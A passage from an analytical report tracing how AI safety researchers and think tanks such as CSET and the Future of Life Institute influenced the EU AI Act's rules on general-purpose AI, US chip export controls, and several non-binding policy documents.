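Think-tank briefs were the most obvious public way to reach officials. Toner and Acharya published their study as a CSET brief. They reported that safety might make up less than 1% of AI research, but made no recommendation to any government. An official who wanted to raise that share would have needed to decide how much to spend, which agency should spend it and which subjects were eligible. Choosing the subjects would have been the hardest part, since Toner and Acharya found the boundaries of safety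 research unclear. Other CSET briefs did make detailed recommendations, notably about export controls on chipmaking equipment.

Multi-author reports had a wider audience. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which 26 researchers published in February 2018, warned that criminals and hostile states could use AI for hacking, propaganda and physical attacks. It called on policymakers to work closely with technical researchers to investigate and prevent such uses. A ministry could respond by meeting with researchers, but to do more it would have had to choose a particular misuse and decide what to require of whom. Having many authors gave a report authority, but all of them had to accept its recommendations.

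Responses to official consultations were closer to usable law, because officials had already written a text or a set of questions. In August 2021, the Future of Life Institute asked for the EU's draft AI Act to cover general-purpose AI systems. The draft already included a regulator and a system of penalties, but to accept the request the Commission still had to define these systems and decide which duties should apply to them. The request also competed with hundreds of other submissions, many of them from companies.

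Draft legal text left officials the least to do, but the community seems to have published very little of it before 2023. A good example came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created and whose members included CSET's Jason Matheny. Its final report, published in March 2021, included draft legislation. Congressional staff could copy the provisions into a bill without having to work out what the commission meant.

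### From a recommendation to a clause of law

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which almost 60 researchers published in April 2020, shows that a sensible recommendation could still need a lot of work before it became law. The report proposed ten ways to make AI developers' claims easier to check. One was for developers to share more information about AI incidents, meaning undesired or unexpected behaviour that causes or could cause harm. A company that publishes its failures embarrasses only itself, while its competitors learn from them, so each company has a reason to wait for the others. The report therefore suggested that developers share incidents through collaborative channels.

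A manager at an AI company could have started work on the recommendation the next day, but a government lawyer would first have had to answer several questions it left open. The European Commission answered them a year later with a reporting duty in its draft AI Act.

| Question | The 2020 recommendation | The 2021 draft AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports? | AI developers | Providers of high-risk AI systems on the EU market |
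| What do they report? | Unexpected or undesired behaviour that causes or could cause harm | Serious incidents, such as a death or major disruption of critical infrastructure, and malfunctions that breach fundamental-rights law |
| Who receives the report? | Other developers and the public, partly through collaborative channels | The market surveillance authority in the country where the incident happened |
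| By when? | No deadline | Within 15 days of the provider learning of the incident |
| What if they don't? | No penalty | A fine of up to €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher |

Each answer depended on further definitions. A provider was roughly whoever developed a system, or had someone develop it, and put it on the market under their own name. If a company built a recruitment tool on another firm's language model, and the tool began rejecting every applicant over 50, the company would have been the provider of the high-risk system, while the firm that trained the model might not have had to report anything. The phrase "AI developers" covers both companies without distinguishing between them.

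The wording of the 2021 clause suggests that it came from the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices rather than from the 2020 report. That regulation already required manufacturers to report serious incidents within 15 days, the same deadline as in the clause, and its language was very similar. The Commission was modelling the AI Act on EU product-safety law, so its lawyers had most of the clause before the researchers made their recommendation. The report might still have helped persuade someone that AI incidents mattered, but nothing in the clause's text shows that it did.

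The draft also missed much of what the researchers wanted. They hoped that developers would learn from one another's mistakes, but under the draft, reports went to public authorities, which had no general duty to pass the lessons on. To follow the recommendation, the clause would have needed at least a duty on the authorities to publish anonymous summaries and some protection from fines for companies that reported promptly. In American aviation, pilots who report their mistakes to a system run by NASA have long had limited protection from penalties. A drafter could have adapted those rules, but would still have had to decide which AI incidents were too serious for that protection.

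## How did general-purpose AI enter the EU AI Act?

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act included no rules for general-purpose AI systems, which can do many different tasks, including some they weren't built for. National governments added the category seven months later but initially exempted developers from almost all duties. By December 2022, they had agreed to impose duties on developers once the Commission had worked out the details. The Future of Life Institute had lobbied for such duties since 2021, but the governments adopted little of its wording.

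The Commission drafts EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, made up of national ministers, then amend the draft separately and negotiate a common text. A different country takes over the Council's Presidency every six months, chairing the Council and writing its compromise drafts. Slovenia held the Presidency in the second half of 2021, followed by France and then the Czech Republic.

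### The expert group and the 2021 proposal

The Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018, and the group presented its ethics guidelines in April 2019. The guidelines listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. Vestager had said that the rules would build on the group's work, and according to Corporate Europe Observatory, the first draft of the AI Act drew heavily on it. Four of the draft's requirements for high-risk systems clearly resembled the group's: human oversight, robustness, good data and transparency.

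The safety community had far less presence in the group than companies did, although Jaan Tallinn was a member. Corporate Europe Observatory found that nearly half the members represented businesses, including Google and IBM, and that nine of those from universities and civil society had funding ties to big technology companies. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained that it had deleted its "red lines", the uses of AI it would have ruled out altogether. He called the result "ethics-washing".

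The guidelines covered AI systems in general, but the Commission attached most of its legal duties to particular uses. It proposed to ban a few, such as social scoring, and listed others as high-risk, such as marking exams or screening job applicants. Whether a system counted as high-risk depended mainly on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider had specified. This made it hard to classify a language model that could mark exams, translate contracts and write poems, because it had no single intended purpose.

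The Commission at first considered a definition of general-purpose AI unnecessary "as only high-risk use is regulated", according to Council minutes obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory. On this view, anyone who turned a language model into an exam marker would have to comply, so the Act would still cover the high-risk use. Critics thought this put the duties on the wrong company. In the Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*, a group that included Timnit Gebru and researchers from the AI Now Institute argued that the draft "effectively exempted" the original developers from several requirements. The group were mostly AI ethics researchers, and they wanted much the same thing as the Future of Life Institute.

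### Article 52a

The Future of Life Institute opened a Brussels office in mid-2021, just as discussion of the proposal began. Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, joined in May and worked in a team of three, according to a NEWS.am summary of a Politico article. In August the Institute asked the Commission to cover general-purpose systems. On 30 November the Slovenian Presidency presented a partial compromise text with a new Article 52a, headed "General purpose AI systems".

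The article did almost the opposite of what the Institute had asked, although those dates suggest a quick success. The Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), a later French draft, reproduces the article's wording, under which selling or using general-purpose systems would not "by themselves only, make those systems subject to the provisions of this Regulation". Anyone who marketed such a system under their own name for a regulated purpose, or built it into a product with such a purpose, would become the provider and take on the duties.

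One could read Article 52a as a clarification, because the Commission already intended to regulate uses, and the words "by themselves only" left room for duties once somebody chose a high-risk use for a system. If OpenAI had sold GPT-3 as a tool for marking exams, for example, OpenAI would have been the provider.

But a developer could also read it as an exemption. An accompanying recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the law, added that general-purpose systems should not be considered to have an intended purpose. Most duties depended on a system's intended purpose, so a company that sold only the underlying model would have avoided them, no matter how many high-risk products its customers built.

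Suppose a small Belgian firm had built an exam-marking tool on an American language model. As the provider, the firm would have had to show that the training data were relevant, representative and free of errors, without having seen them. Article 52a gave it no right to demand the data from the model's developer.

Some people in the safety community still leaned towards the Slovenian text. They thought having no rules for general-purpose AI was better than having rules designed for other products, and that leaving it out would make suitable rules easier to write later.

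### The Institute's wording and the French draft

The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (May 2022) proposed replacement articles for the Act. It defined a general-purpose system as one "able to perform generally applicable functions", such as translation or image recognition, with multiple intended and unintended purposes. It explained that a system that recognises skin cancer has one purpose, one that also finds potholes has two, and a general-purpose system may have many more.

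Under the proposed Article 4a, providers would have to fully meet the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and meet the other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible". They would also have to assess foreseeable misuse, give safety information to the companies that used their systems, and regularly check for new risks. Under Article 4b, a notified body (an outside organisation that a government has authorised to check products) would take part in an assessment before the system went on sale.

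The Institute based its case mostly on ordinary product safety. It argued that one flaw in a widely used model could spread to hundreds of applications. An anti-Muslim bias that researchers had found in one system, for example, might end up in news articles, teaching materials and chatbots. It also argued that small European companies could not be expected to find and fix such flaws in American models. The Institute credited much of this second argument to ALLAI, a Dutch organisation founded by three members of the Commission's expert group. The paper did not mention human extinction, the Institute's best-known concern.

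The French Presidency of the Council of the EU circulated its own draft on 13 May. It deleted Article 52a and put duties on the developers of general-purpose systems that "may be used as high risk AI systems" or as parts of them. These developers would have to manage risks, control the quality of their data, write technical documentation and instructions, and make their systems accurate, robust and secure. The draft left out two of the high-risk requirements, automatic record-keeping and human oversight. Developers would also have to cooperate with other companies that built high-risk products on their systems.

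This was much closer to what the Institute wanted, but the shared wording doesn't show that the Institute was responsible. Both texts listed image and speech recognition, audio and video generation, pattern detection, question answering and translation as typical functions. The same list had appeared in the Slovenian recital six months earlier, so the Institute had taken it from the Council.

The timing is also weak evidence that the Institute's paper influenced the French draft. The Institute described the French as still considering whether to move Article 52a, which suggests that it finished the paper before the French draft circulated. French officials would have had at most two weeks to use it. The Institute could have given them its ideas earlier in private, but others had also criticised the Slovenian text. Lilian Edwards, who wrote a report on the Act for the Ada Lovelace Institute,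 told the New Statesman that the French proposal was a big improvement, though not perfect. Google itself had suggested one of the proposal's two main demands, that developers pass information to their customers.

### Lobbying and the December 2022 text

At a meeting on 17 May, some member states welcomed the French draft and others said that general-purpose AI should "not be covered by the regulation", according to minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained.

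Technology companies objected. Google told the Commission that the French proposal "completely shifts the burden to GPAI providers". In a paper dated 11 July, it argued that general-purpose systems were not high-risk in themselves because they were "purpose neutral", as TIME reported. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft wrote in an open letter to the Czech Presidency that autumn that there was no need for a special section on general-purpose AI. TIME attributes the same sentence to an industry group. OpenAI, which employed some of the best-known safety researchers, also argued in 2022 that its systems should not be classed as high-risk, according to a TIME report relayed in *OpenAI lobbied EU AI Act artificial intelligence regulations*.

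The companies argued that nobody could comply without knowing what a system was for. The argument holds for some requirements. A developer can't decide how a teacher should supervise an exam-marking system without knowing how the school will use it. But the argument is much weaker for data quality and security, because the developer chose the training data and controls the model, while the school and the firm that sold it the system may know very little about either.

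In September, BSA, a software trade association that Microsoft had helped create, urged the EU to reject the rules. That month, the American government warned the Czech Presidency in an informal paper that duties for all general-purpose providers would be burdensome and sometimes impossible to meet. The Presidency also changed the main article in September to "tailor the requirements" (Council of the EU, 2022). It now wanted the Commission to decide how the requirements should apply (Agence Europe, *Czech Presidency of EU Council specifies European Commission's means of action*).

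On 18 November the member states' ambassadors unanimously sent the final version to ministers without changes, according to the Council of the EU. The ministers adopted it on 6 December as their general approach, which is their position for negotiations with Parliament. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, too late to affect the wording. Lee and Chaudhry note in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models* that few people outside the field had heard of general-purpose AI when the Commission made its proposal, but the Council had been arguing about it for a year by the time ChatGPT was released.

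The table compares the Institute's request with the two later Council texts.

| Question | Institute, May 2022 | French draft, May 2022 | Council, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a system general-purpose? | What it is able to do | What its provider intends it to do | What its provider intends it to do |
| Which systems have duties? | All of them | Those that may be used as high-risk systems or parts of them | Those that may be used as high-risk systems or parts of them |
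| Which high-risk requirements apply? | Accuracy, robustness and security in full, and the rest as far as possible | Most, but not record-keeping or human oversight | All, as adapted by the Commission |
| When do they apply? | When the Act applies | When the Act applies | After a further Commission act, due within 18 months of the law's entry into force |
| Who checks compliance? | The provider and an outside body | The provider | The provider |
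| Can a provider avoid the duties? | No general exception | Yes, by ruling out high-risk uses in good faith, or by being a small or medium-sized company | Yes, on similar grounds |

The exception for ruling out high-risk uses could have let a developer avoid the special duties by writing "not for high-risk uses" in its instructions. The exclusion would not apply if the developer had good reason to expect misuse, but a regulator would have to show that. The Institute's proposal had no such exception and would have required developers to look for possible misuse in advance.

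### Two accounts of who won

Politico reported in late 2022 that the Institute had influenced some of the most contested parts of the Act over the previous year, and that Google and Microsoft had been on the losing side of its arguments. According to NEWS.am's summary, Politico's evidence included praise from Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss. Zenner described the Institute's staff as pragmatic, with legal and technical expertise, but sometimes too worried about technology.

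Corporate Europe Observatory reached nearly the opposite conclusion in February 2023. It argued that lobbying by technology companies and the US government had persuaded the Council to "kick the can down the road" by leaving the rules to a later Commission act. It expected Parliament to do the same and called the delay a win for industry.

Politico's account fits the Council's shift between November 2021 and December 2022 from protecting developers of general-purpose AI to agreeing that many of them should have duties. Companies that wanted no special section didn't get their way. In Parliament, the right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists group proposed an amendment worded almost identically to the start of Article 52a, so the exemption could still be revived.

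Zenner's praise is only modest evidence that the Institute caused the change, because he could judge its work in Parliament, but the Council wrote the 2022 text. The closest link to a lawmaker is also in Parliament. According to the Institute, Voss had proposed a version of its recommendation on the definition. This shows that they agreed and were probably in contact, but not who had the idea first. Politico also reported that Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two MEPs leading work on the Act, wanted a wider ban on manipulative AI, which the Institute also supported.

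Corporate Europe Observatory's account better explains the form the duties took. Companies said the requirements were impossible to apply to general-purpose systems, and the Council then asked the Commission to adapt them. WSGR Data Advisor's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022), from an American law firm, judged the Council's text more business-friendly overall than the Commission's proposal. The Council also refused the Institute's request for outside assessment, which would have been a real check on developers.

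Still, Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledged that the Council's secrecy made it hard to tell how lobbying had affected the outcome. Governments disagreed about regulating general-purpose AI, which gave them their own reasons to postpone the details. Some companies disliked the delay. In the *Open letter on the proposed regulation of artificial intelligence* (2022), Czech companies and academics complained that the Presidency was rushing to finish and leaving key questions to later Commission acts. BusinessEurope (2022), a large employers' group, welcomed parts of the text but said it remained "gravely troubled" by the Act's direction.

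Companies had better access to politicians. By mid-January 2023, MEPs had reported 1,012 meetings about AI with 551 lobbying organisations, and businesses and trade associations accounted for 56% of them, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Google had 28 meetings and Microsoft 14, while the Institute was not among the ten organisations with the most meetings. These figures leave out meetings with MEPs' assistants, who do much of the drafting, and all meetings with national governments, so they are little help in judging the lobbying that shaped the Council's text.

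The two accounts partly address different questions. People who wanted duties for developers made progress on whether the Act should include those duties, while companies gained time and avoided outside checks. Corporate Europe Observatory's later report, *Byte by byte* (2023), says that the Council extended some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but left the hard questions to the Commission. The texts support that description, but they don't show that the Institute caused the extension or that corporate lobbying caused the deferral.

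### The 2024 law and its enforcement

The Council's 2022 provision never became law. Parliament wanted specific rules for the large models that companies build other products on, and the final negotiations in 2023 produced a new system. France, Germany and Italy resisted strict rules, and the European AI companies Mistral and Aleph Alpha lobbied alongside American companies. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) reports that the share of MEPs' meetings on AI held with companies had risen to 66% that year. The Future of Life Institute and Corporate Europe Observatory both signed Avaaz's *Human rights in the AI Act*, a letter urging negotiators not to settle for voluntary codes.

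The negotiators moved the duties from general-purpose systems to the underlying models. All providers of these models, apart from some that release them openly, must write technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate and test their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) describes this as a change from "high" to "systemic" risk. The duties now depend on a model's capabilities and reach as well as the use a customer chooses for it.

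This version came closer to some of the Institute's 2022 requests. The law defines a general-purpose model by what it is "capable of" doing, and developers can't avoid their duties by forbidding high-risk uses. The Institute did not get compulsory assessment by a notified body. By then many others also wanted such rules, so the final law is weak evidence of the Institute's influence.

The delay also differed from what Corporate Europe Observatory had feared. The Council's 2022 text gave the Commission up to 18 months after the law entered into force to adapt the requirements. *AI Act Next steps* (2024) lists the final rules for general-purpose models as applying after 12 months. The law entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties began to apply in August 2025.

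The Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later, on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order providers to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU has postponed most duties for high-risk uses until at least December 2027, a delay the Council of the EU blamed on late technical standards, among other problems. The Commission can therefore enforce rules it left out of its 2021 proposal before most of the high-risk rules central to that proposal apply.

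Companies continued to contest the details after the law passed. The Commission organised a code of practice to explain how providers could comply. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* argues that companies used privileged access to weaken the code.

24 Chasa's *Страхове от AI разтърсиха Силициевата долина, Европа обаче остава спокойна* reports that the Commission's AI Office, which supervises the models, has also hired outside safety experts, including researchers from METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI systems. Companies must address risks including losing control of a model. *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that many officials in the office's safety unit have links to effective altruism and that concern about catastrophes is gaining influence there. Those officials may now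 have more effect on what companies must do than the Institute's proposed articles had in 2022.

People still disagree about whether the AI Office has enough staff and money. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, raised the question that October in interviews with Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act with Tudorache, and Risto Uuk, the contact named on the Institute's 2022 paper. They also discussed who should pay when an AI agent causes harm during testing, before the agent goes on the market. The Commission had proposed a separate AI liability directive but later withdrew it.

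## What did the United States, Britain and the United Nations take up?

Only one of the five cases below led to binding rules. On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. CSET had been recommending controls on the equipment since 2020, and several of its staff had later joined the White House. But officials acted mainly to keep a military and technological lead over China, and they did not follow all of CSET's advice.

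| Case | Level of uptake | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| US chip export controls, October 2022 | 4: in force | Exporters must get a licence, which officials usually refuse |
| AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency | 2: non-binding document | Nothing |
| California's 2018 resolution on the Asilomar principles | 2: non-binding document | Nothing |
| Britain's National AI Strategy, 2021 | 2: non-binding document | Nothing |
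| A ban on autonomous weapons, at the United Nations | 1: discussed | Nothing |

### CSET's proposals on chips

Training a large AI system takes thousands of advanced chips. Few factories can make them, and those factories depend on machines that even fewer companies sell. Khan and Flynn argued in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020) that the United States and its allies should use this to their advantage. Both worked at CSET, and Flynn had earlier worked on AI governance at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

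The United States, the Netherlands and Japan held over 90% of the world market for chipmaking equipment, and China about 2%. Only ASML, a Dutch company, made extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon. China planned to spend $150 billion on its chip industry over ten years. Khan and Flynn thought the money would not buy leading-edge factories if the three countries stopped selling China the equipment.

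Khan and Flynn wanted the three governments to refuse licences to export machines that could print chips with transistors of 45 nanometres (nm) or smaller. The governments already required a licence for these exports but usually granted it. Smaller transistors make faster and more efficient chips, and the best factories had reached 5 nm by 2020. Khan and Flynn estimated that controls on equipment would reduce China's share of the world's chipmaking capacity from 15.2% to 10.6%, or from 3% to 0.2% when adjusted for the quality of the chips.

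Khan and Flynn thought China should still be able to buy advanced chips for peaceful commercial use, because a ban on the chips themselves would push Chinese customers towards Chinese factories. As long as China could not make such chips, the countries that made them could withhold them from its armed forces and surveillance agencies.

They also expected equipment makers to lose little in the long run. World demand for chips does not depend on where the factories are, so a machine that ASML could not sell in China would eventually go to a factory elsewhere. *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, expressed less confidence, because China was the largest market for the three big American equipment makers, which used profits from older technology to stay competitive in newer technology.

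In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan (2021) set out a longer list of controls. He wanted governments to normally refuse licences for advanced printing machines, some specialised materials, and the software that factories need. He also listed options for controlling chips made abroad with American equipment and for restricting access to cloud computing. But he advised against acting alone where another country could supply the same product.

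In 2022, before the rule came out, CSET gave a stronger warning in *Preserving the Chokepoints*. It advised the government to avoid unilateral controls on chipmaking equipment altogether and to set up a new export-control group with Japan, the Netherlands and a few other allies. American companies already made much of their equipment abroad. Applied Materials, one of the largest, said half of its manufacturing was in Singapore, and ordinary American controls would not usually stop it shipping machines from there to China.

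### The rule of 7 October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued the restrictions as an interim final rule, and the equipment restrictions took effect the same day. The bureau asked for comments in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), but the government had already decided to apply the rule. The controls therefore reached level four without going through level three, a public draft.

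Alan Estevez, the official responsible, explained the rule three weeks later in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), the transcript of a think-tank event. It had five main parts:

- Companies needed a licence to sell China the most powerful chips for AI and supercomputers. This covered chips made abroad with American technology, so a Chinese firm could not design such a chip and have it made in Taiwan.
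- They also needed a licence to sell equipment for making advanced chips. For logic chips, which do calculations, the limit was 14 nm.
- The rule restricted parts that Chinese companies could use to build the equipment themselves.
- American citizens and residents could not help advanced Chinese chip factories without permission.
- Twenty-eight Chinese organisations that worked on supercomputers faced further restrictions.

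China could still make older chips of 28 nm and above, for products such as washing machines. The table compares the rule with CSET's advice.

| Question | CSET's advice, 2020–2022 | The October 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Which equipment? | Machines that can print chips of 45 nm or smaller, and other equipment that only the United States and its allies make | Equipment for logic chips of 14 nm or smaller, and for advanced memory chips |
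| Would officials grant licences? | Normally not | Normally not for Chinese-owned factories, but case by case for factories owned by allied firms |
| Could China still buy advanced chips? | Yes, for peaceful commercial use | Not the most powerful ones |
| Should the United States act alone? | Only where no other country could supply the product (2021), and not on equipment (2022) | It acted alone and asked its allies to follow |

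The rule's controls on equipment were narrower than CSET had advised, but its controls on chips were much broader. For example, Khan and Flynn's proposal would have allowed a Chinese company to buy the best AI chips for recommending films, while under the rule the company needed a licence that it was unlikely to get.

Estevez defended acting alone by saying that the roughly 11 American tools on the new list had no foreign competitors yet, although ASML or the Japanese firm Tokyo Electron might develop some in time. That fits Khan's 2021 test fairly well. Estevez also said that allies had wanted to see the United States put "skin in the game" before they acted. Ambrose (2022) wrote in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* that the administration had reportedly pressed other countries for similar controls, but went ahead without public commitments from them.

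CSET's warning about foreign factories proved correct. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how companies could legally sell China equipment made overseas, as long as no Americans helped to make, sell, install or service it. The US government did not close this gap until 2024.

The lack of allied support mattered too. In September 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm chip. Its manufacturer, SMIC, had made the chip without extreme ultraviolet machines, by using older printing machines several times on each layer. Khan and Flynn had wanted allied governments to withhold those older machines as well, and the United States could not easily do so alone because the leading suppliers were Dutch and Japanese. The Netherlands agreed in March 2023 to restrict the most advanced of them, and Japan adopted similar controls. The United States got much of the allied support that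 CSET had wanted, but only after it had acted.

CSIS warned that stopping China at too old a generation of chips, as a 45 nm limit might have done, could disrupt the world's supply of the basic chips used in consumer electronics at a time of high inflation. The narrower American rule reduced that risk.

### From CSET to the White House

The strongest evidence that CSET's work mattered is that some of its staff moved into government. Tarun Chhabra, a senior fellow, became senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates security policy for the president. CSET reported his appointment shortly before Joe Biden took office in January 2021. Saif Khan joined the NSC staff that April.

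Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, held three White House posts at once, according to CSET's *Former IARPA Head Lands Three New White House Tech Roles*. He advised the president on technology and national security, coordinated work on both at the National Security Council, and was deputy director for national security at the White House science office. He left in June 2022, four months before the rule came out.

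Matheny also brought in Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow experts from universities. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. The news site Semafor called Buchanan one of the "key architects" of the chip controls.

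The new officials worked on the same issue in government, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank that interviewed 33 former Biden officials. It reports that many of Biden's leading technology advisers had developed their thinking on chips at places such as CSET, and that Chhabra played a key role in export controls. Chhabra and Chris McGuire, another NSC official, led the search for weak points in China's chip supply and the legal powers to exploit them.

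McGuire had been research director at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and had not come from CSET. Matheny was a member of the commission, which had recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. The CSET staff were therefore part of a wider group of security specialists who agreed on the need for controls, some of whom had no connection with AI safety.

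The Carnegie Endowment's account also has an acknowledged bias, because it relies partly on former officials describing their own achievements. Chhabra and McGuire are among those thanked in the report for their help. People who pushed for a policy tend to remember their own part in it most clearly. But the report also draws on a senior official at the Treasury, which had argued against strict controls.

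Critics have pointed to a possible conflict of interest. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for most of CSET's work, was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep chip controls. ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* introduces Chhabra as Anthropic's head of national security policy. Senator Ted Cruz wrote in 2024 that experts on loan from outside organisations might be shaping policy for those organisations' funders. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

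Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic can't explain why CSET first recommended equipment controls, because Khan and Flynn published their proposal in April 2020, before Anthropic had raised any money. The investment might still give later supporters of the policy a financial reason to defend it, and it shows how few people funded both the research and the companies.

### The argument inside the administration

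The NSC's technology staff settled on their approach in the summer of 2021, in a strategy paper that the president's most senior security advisers approved. The staff had a first plan for the controls by the end of the year, but the government took about ten more months to issue the rule because its departments disagreed about how far to go.

The Carnegie Endowment reports that the NSC, the Pentagon, the State Department and the Energy Department favoured tough controls, while the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative were more cautious. Treasury officials doubted that the United States could slow China down for long. They thought it better to keep China dependent on American technology, which would also give American negotiators something to bargain with. They expected China to put more effort into making its own chips if it lost access to the best ones.

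Khan and Flynn had used much the same argument for continuing to sell chips. They disagreed with the Treasury about equipment because they believed that the right controls could stop China from making advanced chips at all. CSET's research was useful to the NSC because it suggested that China lacked the expertise to replace foreign machines, which gave supporters of the controls an answer to the Treasury's main objection. This is the clearest sign that officials used the research itself, as well as hiring the researchers.

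Companies lobbied hard, and one NSC official described a "scorched-earth campaign" by chipmakers such as Nvidia, while equipment makers were generally more supportive. Estevez gave a milder account in public, saying companies mostly wanted clear rules that applied equally to their foreign competitors. Biden sided with the NSC, but the Carnegie Endowment concludes that the lobbying and the disputes between departments slowed the decision and made the first controls more cautious.

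Nvidia learned on 26 August 2022 that it could no longer freely sell its best AI chips to China. The news became public on 1 September. According to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, it caused weeks of confusion because the government had not yet explained the wider policy. On 16 September Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, announced that the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, instead of trying to stay only a few generations ahead.

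Sullivan's new aim went further than the commission's two-generation lead. It is also why the rule covered chips that CSET would have let China buy. Officials feared that China could connect many older chips to match the computing power of newer ones, so a lead of one or two generations might not be enough.

The timing of the announcement depended partly on chance. One official told the Carnegie Endowment that China's angry reaction to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August "enabled us to pull the trigger". Estevez said only that the timing "just worked out", because the rule was ready. These accounts can both be true, since CSET's former staff could prepare a policy in 2021 without being able to choose when the president would accept the diplomatic consequences.

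### National security and AI safety

Officials gave military reasons for the rule. In a summary quoted in the CSIS analysis, the Bureau of Industry and Security said the controls concerned high-end chips "used in military applications". Estevez said at CNAS that the government's actions were "purely about national security". He talked about sensors, radar and precision-guided weapons, and about China's use of AI to suppress its own people. Before joining the Commerce Department, he was the Pentagon's second-ranking weapons buyer.

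Other officials had a longer-term concern, closer to the safety community's. The Carnegie Endowment reports that they saw the controls as essential to winning a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. They believed that AI would improve greatly as companies used more computing power, so small restrictions early would have large effects later. That belief was unusual in Washington. The controls came a month before ChatGPT, when few people outside the AI companies were sure that larger systems would keep getting better, as speakers point out in CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*.

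The safety community had taken the prospect of very powerful AI seriously for years, and its members may well have helped spread that view in government. NSC officials could also have picked it up from their informal contacts at the leading AI companies, whose engineers could see AI improving firsthand.

The evidence suggests that officials who expected very powerful AI wanted to win the race rather than prevent an accident. The rule made it harder for China to train large systems, but it did not require anyone to test such systems or keep them under human control. American companies could still use as many of the restricted chips as they could afford. According to the Carnegie Endowment, AI safety entered the administration's talks with China only late in Biden's term.

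CSET's papers included both motives but gave them very unequal weight. Khan wrote that control of advanced chips would help democracies ensure that people developed and used new technologies safely and ethically. He also listed arms races among the dangers if China could make such chips itself. But most of his argument concerned military power, human rights and secure supplies.

The controls might still make AI safer, because a country with a large lead can slow down and test its systems without falling behind. But a policy of keeping the largest possible lead gives officials a reason not to slow down, and it may persuade China to speed up. Open Philanthropy had funded CSET partly because it thought American security officials were too focused on superiority, yet the controls, which best demonstrate CSET's influence, put superiority first.

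### Three documents without legal force

In the other American and British cases, no government or company had to give anything up, so none of them involved this kind of choice.

NIST, the US standards agency, worked on its AI Risk Management Framework through 2022 and published the first full version in January 2023. The framework helps organisations identify, measure and reduce the risks of their AI systems. It is voluntary, which puts it at level two. If a company changed its testing to follow the framework, the relevant part would move to level four, but only inside that company. NIST invited comments from anyone, so companies, ethics researchers and safety researchers could all try to influence the text. The general advice to test systems and document the results could have come from any of them.

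California's legislature passed a resolution endorsing the Asilomar AI Principles in 2018, five years before the 2023 one described earlier. The 2018 resolution expressed the legislature's opinion and created no offence, regulator, budget or new legal duties for AI companies. But it shows that the principles could reach elected politicians within about 18 months of publication. The principles were easy to support because they were vague, which also made them hard to enforce.

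Britain's National AI Strategy of September 2021 came closer to the safety community's central concern. In it, the government said it took seriously the long-term risk of non-aligned artificial general intelligence. This statement placed no obligations on companies and set no standard for safe systems, but it was notable because governments seldom mentioned the risk in 2021.

The wording is also better evidence of the community's influence than anything in the Californian resolution, which contained openly borrowed text. "Non-aligned" comes from alignment research, and ethics researchers and business groups rarely used such terms to describe the dangers of AI. The idea therefore probably reached the strategy from the safety community, either directly or through an official who had read its work. Two of the community's oldest centres were in Oxford and Cambridge, within easy reach of British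 officials. We can't tell from the sentence which researcher or adviser persuaded them to include it.

### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which can select and kill targets by themselves, asked for an international treaty to ban the weapons. Their support came from beyond the AI safety community, including researchers from many parts of AI and human rights and disarmament groups.

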